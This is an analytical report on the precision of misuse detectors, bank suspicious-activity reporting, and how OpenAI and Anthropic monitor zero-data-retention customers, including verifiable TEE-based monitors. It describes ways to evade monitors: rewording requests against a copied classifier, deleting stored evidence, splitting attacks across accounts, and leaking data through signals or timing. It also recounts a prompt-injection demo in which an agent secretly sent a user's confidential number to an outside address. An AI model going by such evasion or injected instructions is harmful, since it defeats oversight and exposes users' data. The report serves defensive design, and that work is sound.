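Researchers could measure tracing's error rate if they knew who owned enough of the addresses. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) proposes building a standard collection of addresses with known owners, so that researchers could measure the reliability of tracing as they do for DNA testing. The police sometimes obtain this ownership data when they seize an illegal service. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*, used records from a mixer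 and two darknet markets to check Chainalysis's labels. Such tests cover only services that the police have caught, which may be easier to trace than the rest.

Most tracing results never face a challenge like Sterlingov's. American police can use them to get a search warrant, which has to meet a lower standard than expert testimony, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* explains. An exchange can close an account without going to court.

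### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Three numbers determine how many of its alerts are right. One is the detection rate, r. The others are the base rate, p, which is the share of all cases that are harmful, and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags by mistake. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is then:

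precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose an AI provider receives 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 100. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If staff read every flagged request, only about 0.9% of those they read would be harmful.

The same detector would do much better where harm is more common. Binance said that 0.007% of its transaction volume in June 2025 was directly linked to illicit wallets, according to ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats*. The figure is disputed and measures money rather than the number of payments, but it gives a rough base rate for an exchange. By contrast, the Dutch court that convicted Alexey Pertsev traced almost 30% of the ether deposited in the mixer Tornado Cash to thefts.

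| Where the detector is used | Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI requests in the example | 0.001% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| An exchange, using Binance's figure | 0.007% | 90% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| A mixer, using the Dutch court's figure | 30% | 90% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

This is one reason to be careful with results like MixGuard's. A detector that is right 96% of the time among mixer transactions, many of which involve stolen money, could be wrong most of the time among ordinary payments.

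Raising the detection rate would hardly improve the accuracy of the AI provider's alerts. Even if the classifier found all 100 harmful requests, only 1% of its alerts would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.0009%. If it instead added a second check that kept 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 100 false alerts would remain, so 45% would be correct. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might wrongly flag a security researcher's question about malware.

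Banks have published enough figures for a similar calculation. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If every report was justified and every other alert was a false alarm, precision was 640,000 / 16,000,000, or 4%. False alarms, f(1 − p) in the formula, were therefore 24 times as common as true alarms, rp.

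A report records only a suspicion, so the share of alerts that uncovered a crime was probably lower. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that share applied to all 640,000 reports, about 26,000 alerts led to a follow-up, or one in every 625 alerts. Neither calculation shows how many criminals the banks missed, since nobody knows the base rate or the detection rate.

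### What the reports achieve

The number of reports is the best-documented outcome. The U.S. Treasury says that about 1.6 million reports in 2021, or 42% of the total, involved identity problems such as stolen or false documents, which implies about 3.8 million reports in all. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. But the increase may not mean that banks were finding more crime. A bank risks a large fine if it misses something and usually faces no penalty for an unnecessary report, so it has good reason to report when in doubt.

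It is much less clear how many reports the authorities use. The Bank Policy Institute's 4% counts only cases where investigators contacted the bank, but they can also read a report without contacting it. The institute was also arguing for lighter rules. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated about 10% of reports further, but countries count reports and investigations differently.

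Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, report a far more favourable figure. In about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, a bank or another business had filed a report connected to the main suspect. This figure and the 4% can both be true. Suppose banks file 1,000 reports and investigators bring 40 cases, 35 of which involve people named in a report. Nearly 88% of the cases then have a report, but no more than a few per cent of the reports concern those cases. The IRS figure also includes routine reports of large cash transactions, and it does not show whether a report started the case or investigators found it later.

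The 19 banks in the institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance in a year and employed more than 14,000 people for it. That is about $3,750 for each report they filed, but the money also paid for identity checks and sanctions screening. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, extrapolated from a survey of companies to estimate that financial crime compliance cost $61 billion in the United States and Canada in 2023. The Government Accountability Office, an investigative arm of Congress, examined 11 banks' costs more closely in 2020 and found that compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the whole industry.

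Authorities seem to recover very little criminal money. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU authorities froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1%. Researchers have to guess at total proceeds, so the true shares could be considerably higher or lower. The figures also do not show how much of the recovery resulted from banks' reports, or how many crimes were deterred because the money would have been too hard to launder. Deterrence may be the system's most important benefit, and it is the hardest to measure.

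The evidence on accounts closed in error is weaker still. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2024 that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. Many of those closures had nothing to do with suspected crime, and the committee's figure doesn't separate out mistakes. A bank may be unable to explain its suspicions, so customers often cannot find out what they would need to challenge.

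American prosecutors may produce better data. Gibson Dunn reports that in June 2026 prosecutors subpoenaed several of the largest US banks about customers who had allegedly lost their accounts for political reasons. They asked for names and for the banks' reasons. Even complete answers would cover only this kind of wrongful closure and would leave out innocent customers whom an algorithm mistook for criminals.

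### Proposals to change the system

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed judging institutions' anti-money-laundering programs by their effectiveness. In the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Washington for measuring success "by the volume of paperwork". The rule would direct banks to spend more effort on high-risk customers and less on the rest.

The proposal separates the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering program from how the bank runs it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, if a bank had designed its program properly, regulators could take major action over how it ran the program only for significant or systemic failures, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. Banks would not face extra enforcement solely for responsibly trying new technology, such as machine learning or blockchain tracing.

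This could reduce the pressure to file a report about every doubtful payment. But the proposal defines an effective program mostly by its parts: risk-based controls, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States, staff training and a written plan approved by senior management. A bank could have all of these and still miss most launderers. The proposal does not require banks to measure their detection or false-alarm rates, for example by running known laundering patterns through their systems.

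Banks might also spend too little under the proposal, because regulators would not second-guess an institution's reasonable decisions about resources. FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million in March 2026, partly because its under-resourced program had failed to report suspicious customers in time. Canaccord's failures might still have been serious enough for a fine under the proposal, but regulators could find it harder to correct smaller shortfalls.

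The public could comment on the proposal until June 9, and FinCEN had not adopted a final rule by July 20. Under the draft, institutions would have 12 months to prepare after the final rule, so the changes would not apply before the second half of 2027.

The U.S. Treasury's March 2026 report to Congress addresses a different problem, the speed of cryptocurrency transfers. A thief can move money out of an exchange in minutes, long before anyone reads a suspicious activity report. If the exchange blocks the money without a court order, the customer may sue. The Treasury asked Congress to consider a "hold law" that would protect institutions from liability if they voluntarily froze suspicious cryptocurrency during a short investigation. It expects the law to be especially useful for stablecoins, which criminals often use in the last step before cashing out.

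The recommendation sets no maximum length for a hold and no minimum level of suspicion, though it advises Congress to consider transparency and consumer protection. If an exchange froze money after every alert and 5.9% of its alerts were right, it would freeze the money of about 16 innocent customers for each guilty one. Waiting for an analyst to review each alert would spare many of those customers, but it would also give thieves time to withdraw the money.

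## How AI companies monitor customers whose data they do not keep

Banks and exchanges keep the records they screen, so an analyst can look back through a customer's history after an alert. AI companies have promised some business customers that they will not keep prompts or responses. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI looked for a way to monitor these customers over days or weeks without breaking that promise. They settled on similar arrangements, in which the customer stores the conversations and automated systems search them for misuse.

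### What zero data retention leaves out

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers it approves can keep their prompts and responses out of these logs in two ways. Modified Abuse Monitoring changes only the abuse logs, so a customer can still have OpenAI save a response for later use. Zero data retention (ZDR) also blocks most such saving.

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover every feature. If a hospital uploads a file through OpenAI's file service, OpenAI keeps the file until the hospital deletes it or it expires. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists similar exceptions. For example, Anthropic keeps batch requests for 29 days, even for customers with ZDR.

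Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, even after discarding the conversations, to enforce its usage policy. It also reserves the right to store prompts and responses when it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. If a classifier wrongly flags a hospital's question about malware, Anthropic may keep the flag but not the text that would show the mistake.

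OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for their own users' conduct, including any legally required moderation and reporting. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses to have their staff review prompts flagged by automated moderation, and to restrict users who often break the rules. Both companies therefore depended on customers to police themselves even before the dispute over storage began.

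### The dispute over 30 days of storage

In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it expressly authorised an exception. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the stored data stays with the cloud company. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

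According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. A false alarm could therefore cause Anthropic to store an innocent customer's conversation for about 24 times as long.

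Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

OpenAI took advantage of the opening on August 19 by saying it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told Axios that risks often emerge over several interactions. Anthropic had given the same reason for its rule, so the companies mostly disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert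 and leave the case with the customer.

Anthropic soon moved towards OpenAI's position. On September 1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and talked with every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

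For almost three months, Anthropic served some of its largest customers without a safeguard it had called essential. These were established companies, so the risk may have been small. A count of the attacks Anthropic missed during that time would be better evidence for storing prompts than the cases in its threat reports, but it would struggle to produce one because it did not keep the prompts.

EFS entered public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Microsoft's platform did not yet support EFS. The 30-day rule still applies to customers who use Mythos or Fable models without EFS or a special exemption and now covers the later 5.1 and 5.2 versions too.

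Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage and lose some features, such as submitting requests in batches. If they encrypt the data with their own key, they also cannot make the newest models answer in a fixed format, which many programs rely on to read the answers.

### How the two systems work

According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI's rollout began on September 22. Suppose the hospital from the beginning of this report uses Private Safety Processing, and an intruder has stolen one of its accounts. On Monday the intruder asks which versions of a records system have known flaws. OpenAI's existing safeguards check the request on its own and let it through. The prompt and the response then go into cloud storage that the hospital controls.

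On Wednesday the intruder asks for a script that checks which version a server runs, and on Friday for code that copies files in bulk. Automated systems review these requests together with Monday's. If they detect the pattern, the hospital receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the activity's category and severity. OpenAI might learn, for example, that an account at the hospital had triggered a severe hacking alert.

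OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the conversations, even after an alert. The hospital's security team can look up the three requests in its own storage and discover the theft. If the requests instead came from a systems administrator doing ordinary work, the hospital can appeal and choose which records to show OpenAI.

Anthropic's system works much the same way for the hospital. When EFS finds a threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can download or feed into its existing monitoring software. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up separately. The system searches for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their users' instructions, for example by breaking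 into a database.

The companies differ in what they say they receive. OpenAI says it gets a category and a severity. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them, but it does not say whether Anthropic gets a copy.

A short label protects the hospital's privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. In the earlier example of a classifier that checked 10 million requests, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts were correct. A system that waits for several suspicious requests should be more accurate, but OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate. A company that closed accounts based on the label alone could cut off a hospital whose staff were testing their own defences. Always waiting for the customer's explanation would give an attacker more time.

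### What customers have to trust

OpenAI says its staff cannot see the content, but its software has to read it. DeepLearning.AI points out that a promise about employees is different from a promise about systems. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The program that searches them would still need them in readable form.

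OpenAI did not say in its announcement where the program runs, and its developer documentation refers readers to a separate guide and a white paper for the technical requirements. If the program runs on the customer's machines, the customer can inspect it or restrict what it sends out, but a dishonest customer could study it to learn how to evade detection. If it runs on OpenAI's ordinary servers, OpenAI can keep it secret, but the customer has to trust that it sends out only the label. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could in principle prove to the customer which program was running, and Tetali of OpenAI has proposed using such hardware for safety checks.

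Anthropic has said more about who runs its system. One bank said in the company's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own platform, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays within that company's environment. A hospital using Claude through Amazon would have to trust Amazon to run the checks properly, but would not have to let Anthropic's systems read its stored conversations.

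The AI company decides what counts as suspicious, even though the customer controls the storage. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two plans in August, neither company had published its criteria. Anthropic has since named broad targets, such as offensive hacking, but customers still cannot tell which requests will trigger an alert. They also might not notice if the company widened the search, for instance to catch customers who copy its models.

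Alerts give customers a partial check on the monitoring software. If the software began to flag doctors' questions about abortion, a hospital would see the alerts and could object. This works only if every alert reaches the customer. If a hidden search reported only to the AI company, the hospital wouldn't know about it unless it could see what the software sent out.

Gogia thinks the design can work, since security software has relied on derived signals for a generation, but sees verifying it as the harder problem. DeepLearning.AI wrote in August that neither company had published an independent audit, and called the plans "a roadmap, not a guarantee". DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, which sells Claude.

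Customers who worked on the systems are more positive. In Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026), Zach Powers, the security chief of the healthcare company Abridge, praised OpenAI's willingness to listen. Anthropic's announcement includes many similar endorsements. These endorsements are good evidence that regulated businesses want this kind of arrangement, but they came before either system was widely available and are little evidence of how well the systems catch attackers.

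### When the companies can still keep or read data

Both companies reserve the right to keep some content, and OpenAI can change the terms for a particular customer.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for the API | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's systems and reviewers |
| OpenAI ZDR | Nobody at OpenAI, except for suspected child abuse images | OpenAI's reviewers, for those images |
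| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff and automated systems |
| Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Automated systems, and staff if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the content | OpenAI's systems and reviewers |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in cases such as a flag |
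| EFS with customer storage | The customer | The customer's staff and automated systems |

OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a customer after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, it then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Staff cannot review the content unless the law requires it. OpenAI's documentation for one of its services says these logs may include a sample of requests as well as flagged ones, so some ordinary prompts may be stored.

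Private Retention resembles the rule that Anthropic lost customers over, except that OpenAI chooses which customers it applies to and mostly keeps its staff out of the retained data. OpenAI does not say that it must suspect a customer of anything before applying it. The documentation describes the logs as encrypted but does not mention customer keys, which OpenAI's August announcement promised for content on its own storage.

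Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content, has a stricter condition. OpenAI must consider it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The company makes that judgement itself, and the documentation mentions no outside approval. A hospital that chose OpenAI for its ZDR could therefore lose ZDR because of a risk that only OpenAI had assessed, though the hospital would know in advance and could stop sending patient data.

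The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images also applies under Private Retention, so a mistaken match on a clinical photograph of a child could expose the patient's image to a reviewer.

Legal demands are harder to predict. Anthropic's older form of ZDR does not cover flagged content or data that Anthropic must preserve for a legal case. Ordinary ZDR kept API customers' data out of the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI, but customer-controlled storage weakens that protection because the prompts are now stored. Someone suing the hospital could request them, just as they could request its emails.

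Someone who sues the AI company might also try to get the records. American courts can order a party to produce records in its possession, custody or control. The AI company could argue that the hospital owns the storage and holds the keys, but the other side could point out that the company's software routinely reads the records. As of August, neither company had said what would happen in such a case, according to DeepLearning.AI.

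### When the customer is the abuser

These systems work best when the customer wants to catch the abuser, as a hospital does when someone steals its account or a bank does when an employee plans a fraud. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. Large banks already have staff cleared to read sensitive records, but a small clinic may have nobody to read its alerts.

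Private Safety Processing sends the customer the full alert, which would help a dishonest customer. A criminal group that had obtained approval through a front company would learn which requests the software had flagged, and could keep rewording them until the alerts stopped. Banks, by contrast, have to keep suspicious activity reports secret from the customers concerned.

The group would also control the evidence. Anthropic sends what it calls Sealed Safety Data to customers' storage, but whoever controls a storage account can usually delete its contents. In an appeal, the group could show OpenAI a few harmless conversations and leave out the rest. A provider could detect missing or altered conversations by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would not reveal their contents. The provider would still need the customer's cooperation to read them.

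OpenAI could close the account without seeing any of this, because it receives the category and severity of the misuse. Closing an account stops the abuse on that service and needs less proof than a criminal case. But without the conversations, investigators could not learn what the group had been trying to do, warn its targets or recognise its methods elsewhere. Anthropic's reports on the dating apps and the Russian procurement scheme depended on staff reading the conversations.

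Safety Retention would let OpenAI's staff read some of what the group did next. But OpenAI has to give written notice first, so the group could stop or switch to another model before the reviewers saw anything. The group's earlier conversations would remain in its own storage, and the police might obtain them with a warrant if they acted quickly.

Businesses that resell access are even harder to monitor. The users of the banned biology platform, for example, kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR. A partner that received the alerts might not know who its customers' users were, and might be reluctant to lose those customers. Anthropic is working to extend EFS to outside products that serve eligible customers, and will have to decide which company in the chain receives the alerts.

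Separate storage could also hide an attack that uses more than one customer's account. If the intruder asked for the script through the hospital's account and for the copying code through a software firm's, each customer would hold half of the evidence. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the software can compare two customers' conversations. If it cannot, OpenAI would have to connect the accounts through payment or network data, and each half alone might not trigger an alert.

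AI companies' best protection against dishonest customers whose data they do not keep is to choose carefully whom they approve. OpenAI and Anthropic both agree not to keep data only for eligible organisations. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers, but a new company with no history could be one, so a cautious provider may also turn away honest start-ups.

### Private AI services for individuals

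OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer these protections on personal accounts. Private Safety Processing excludes ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic's ZDR excludes its consumer plans. A doctor who asks about a patient through the hospital's account may have much stronger protection than one who asks the same question through a personal account.

Apple, Google and Meta offer private AI to individuals, but their services have no employer or security team to receive an alert. They also hide who sent each request. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes planning for attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of users' data. A user who asks the model for help with a crime is a different problem, and Meta's protections against spying make it harder to solve.

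Refusals and classifiers inside the TEE would still work. The company could also limit how many anonymous tokens each account receives, which would slow someone who sends hundreds of versions of a prompt. But a user could spread an attack over several conversations, because WhatsApp's TEEs keep nothing between requests.

A safety signal like OpenAI's would be of limited use to Meta. Meta could learn that someone had asked for help with malware, and could tighten its classifiers if many such signals arrived, but it would not know whose account to close. To find out, Meta would have to attach an identity to the signal, and after a false alarm, the company would then know that a particular person's private messages had looked criminal.

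The tasks these services perform may limit the danger. A tool that summarises unread messages gives an attacker little that an ordinary chatbot would not. This limit is weaker for Google's service, which runs Gemini models, and will weaken for the others if they add agents that can write code or act on a user's behalf.

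## Monitors that can prove what they look for

A hospital that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's new safeguards controls the storage for its conversations, but it cannot check what the monitoring software searches for. Several researchers propose running the misuse check inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hospital could then use remote attestation to verify which program reads its prompts, inspect that program's rules, and limit what the program can send out.

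### A search that both sides sign

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a system in which the AI company and its customer both sign a search plan in advance. An open-source language model inside a TEE then carries out the plan. The TEE never runs a question outside the plan, and any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides.

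Roy Rinberg, one of the developers, explains the steps in *Auditor-in-a-Box*. Suppose the hospital agrees to a search for offensive hacking. The TEE creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other. The AI company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy, which it cannot read. Later it submits the signed plan, the encrypted conversations and a question, such as whether anyone at the hospital has sought help breaking into computers in the past month. The TEE checks the question against the plan, decrypts the conversations and runs the classifier. A final step removes everything except the agreed output, which can be a plain yes or no. Because the classifier processes a whole month of conversations, it could connect requests that look harmless individually.

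Rinberg acknowledges that this is no longer zero data retention (ZDR), since the encrypted conversations could leak. The plan also does not stop the company from keeping a readable copy, because its ordinary servers handle each prompt before encrypting it. To rule that out, the hospital would need confidential inference as well.

A customer can appeal a false alarm without showing anyone the text. The customer can correct the data that caused the alarm, or propose another question whose answer would clear the customer, for example by showing that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. The TEE evaluates this evidence under rules that both sides have signed. Rinberg argues that a wrongly flagged customer will always have such evidence, so the classifier can be allowed to raise more alarms.

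That seems too optimistic. Hospital staff who were testing the hospital's own defences might prove it with an employment contract, but the contract would not be in the conversations, and an attacker could forge one. More alarms would also mean more appeals, and most alerts about rare misuse are likely to be false already.

The developers have built an open-source prototype that runs on real confidential hardware. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and a company may ask only what share of them concern work. The company receives the totals and none of the text. The prototype shows that the steps work together, but it does not test the system's security. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a motive to break the system has tried.

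### Writing down every disclosure

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside the TEE by default, along with anything derived from it, such as a summary or a search query. Data may leave only after the system has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

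In the CORDE demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to share the number. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so. The agent obeyed, and its reply mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the log recorded the outgoing request, including the number. A second agent inside the TEE then read the saved conversation and told the provider which page contained the instruction, without revealing the number.

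A provider could use the same mechanism for misuse alerts:

1. The hospital's computer checks the attestation of the service that runs the model, and learns which log that service writes to.
2. A classifier inside the TEE produces an alert. The software blocks the alert from leaving.
3. The service sends a record of the alert to the log, which runs in a separate TEE.
4. The log stores the record and confirms that it has done so.
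5. The service sends the alert to the provider. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.
6. The hospital can read the log at any time. The log numbers each user's records in order and signs the latest number, so a missing record leaves a visible gap.

Attestation alone would not stop a provider from cheating by running two logs with identical, genuine software. The service would write its alerts to log A, while the hospital read log B, which would be empty but pass every check. Researchers call this a split view.

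CORDE prevents it by giving each log an identity. When a log starts, it creates a key pair inside its TEE, and the private key never leaves. The service works with only one log and gives the hospital that log's public key before receiving any data. The hospital then accepts only records that can be verified with that key, and log B's records cannot pass this check. The log also holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to machines that write to the same log, so the provider cannot reopen an old conversation on a machine that writes to a different one.

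Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran a 32-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Across 723 tasks, the average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, although each task involved about 18 outside requests, each of which had to be recorded. All 13,402 requests matched the log.

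The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, which would add over 4% to an answer that took one second. That would still be tolerable for most uses.

CORDE depends on the assumption that the provider will not cheat in ways users could detect. A provider could, for example, log a message in a code that only it could read. The researchers assume it would not, because the record would remain for others to examine, but this deters a provider only if someone does examine it. A provider could also destroy the log. The hospital would see an error, but could not tell sabotage from a crash. A company under a secret government order might accept the damage to its reputation.

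### Proofs that do not rely on hardware

Both designs require trust in the chipmaker. A zero-knowledge proof, the method behind Tornado Cash withdrawals, could in principle avoid this. The hospital would prove that an agreed classifier had labeled its conversations harmless, without showing the conversations to anyone. But producing such a proof for a large model takes far too long. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

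Faster computers would not remove every obstacle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for all checks that need an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor reading a patient's records or a laboratory testing a molecule. Deciding whether a question about toxins is legitimate research can require the same kind of judgement.

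Their argument uses a table of random zeros and ones with *m* columns and 2^*m* rows. Each row stands for a possible molecule, each column for a laboratory test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. A company claims to know a molecule that passed every test, which means a row of zeros. The chance that no such row exists is

(1 − 2^−*m*)^(2^*m*) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

In that case the claim is false. A dishonest company could still pick a row at random and behave as if that row were all zeros. The buyer can catch the lie only by looking up a real entry in that row, which means asking the laboratory about that molecule. So any method that reliably exposes liars must also reveal an honest company's secret molecule to the buyer.

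The problem disappears if the outside source signs its answers. A doctor could sign a judgement, and the patient could then prove to an employer that a valid signed judgement exists. But the doctor still reads the records. In misuse monitoring, a reviewer or a TEE would likewise have to read the prompt, and the proof would hide it only from everyone else. The impossibility also does not apply to a fixed classifier that needs no outside help, whose main obstacle is speed.

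*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them. It rates them on readiness and on performance against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine four roles, such as user or operator, with three levels of skill.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate against | Partly adequate | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | In use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
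| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | In use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Attesting that a model ran in a TEE | 2–3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output | 5–10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Verifiably-scoped monitoring combines a filter with attestation, so it could arrive within a few years. It may come sooner than the table suggests, because Ansari's evidence about companies' products dates from May 2026, six months before OpenAI began testing Private Inference. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven mechanisms they checked.

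None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. One reason, according to Gloria Z, is that attestation covers a single virtual machine, and the operator can start another without the monitor. Rinberg proposes that outside auditors regularly check that the monitor is still connected to the real service. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses a narrower problem with a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent against an attested policy. Several regulators can verify the results without trusting one another. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time, but regulators would still need to know that the company had not run the agent elsewhere.

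### How much a yes or no can reveal

Rinberg's system can limit each search to a one-bit answer, yes or no, but a company that can ask repeatedly can learn much more. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives the example of learning a secret key of *L* bits in *L* questions, by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on.

Rowstron's system lets an outsider question an AI auditor about private data. It allows about 40 questions per session, each answered with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session can reveal at most about 80 bits. That is too few to extract a 256-bit key, but four sessions could reveal about 320 bits, so the limit has to apply across sessions.

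Such limits protect keys better than they protect people. Thirty-three bits can single out one person among eight billion, and one bit can reveal whether a patient had an abortion. The hospital therefore needs the plan to restrict what the questions are about, as well as how many there are.

Safety signals can also leak more information as they accumulate. If a signal had eight categories and four severity levels, it could take 32 values, so it could carry 5 bits. A thousand signals could carry 5,000 bits, enough for dishonest software to spell out about 600 characters of a patient's file. Shiina and colleagues consider this accumulation an open problem for OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Their log would let a customer see every signal, but it would not limit the total.

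A program could also pass information through timing, by answering quickly to mean one thing and slowly to mean another. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes. That would be acceptable for a weekly review but too slow to interrupt an attack.

### Who chooses the classifier

Both parties to a plan must be able to examine the classifier, so Rinberg's design uses an open-weight model. One example plan uses a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters. A model of that size might not reliably detect misuse of a much more capable model.

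An attacker could also download the same classifier and reword a request on their own computer until it passed. Publishing the rules does less harm in a system like Privacy Pools, because a thief who reads the list of accepted deposits still cannot change where the stolen money came from, whereas a prompt has no such history.

Rinberg suggests that the TEE choose at random among several models, but an attacker who could fool two models out of five would still get through 40% of the time. Requiring a majority to approve each request would stop that attacker, though running all five models would cost five times as much as running one.

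Each side could also add a secret filter to catch attempts to manipulate the classifier. The other side would have to let unfamiliar code read the data, but the TEE could limit what the filter sent out and prevent it from changing anything.

A secret classifier would be harder to study, but the customer would have to trust it. A commenter on Rinberg's post describes how it could spy through false alarms. An AI company that wanted to know whether a rival used a certain training method could have the classifier flag the rival for something else whenever it detected that method. The rival would win its appeal, but the company would already know that the rival used the method. The commenter proposes taking classifiers from five companies in five countries and releasing an output only if at least three agree.

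The customer's signature also means less when the customer has little choice. A large bank could negotiate its plan line by line, while a small clinic would probably have to accept the AI company's standard version or go without the model. The clinic would still know what it had accepted, which it does not know today.

### Warning the suspect

Like Private Safety Processing, CORDE would warn a criminal customer about an alert, and its log would show the alert even before the provider received it.

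Verifiably-scoped monitoring is more flexible because a plan can send an output to the AI company alone. The customer would know which subjects the search covered but not whether it had found anything. Once the company acted on an alert, it would have to show the alert to the customer, who could not otherwise appeal.

CORDE's designers could allow sealed records that open after, say, 30 days. A criminal who saw a new sealed record would guess what it meant, so the log would need dummy records at regular intervals. Delayed opening would preserve most of the accountability as long as every record eventually opened. If courts could keep some sealed forever, users would again have to trust that nobody was abusing the exception.

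### Whether a government could widen the search

Some privacy advocates object to any built-in monitor, however narrow. A commenter on Gloria Z's essay warned that little separates monitoring that preserves privacy from monitoring that destroys it, and that some people will exploit any opening. Rinberg's account of the technology supports part of this objection, because the same classifier can search for bioweapons or for political affiliation if given a different description.

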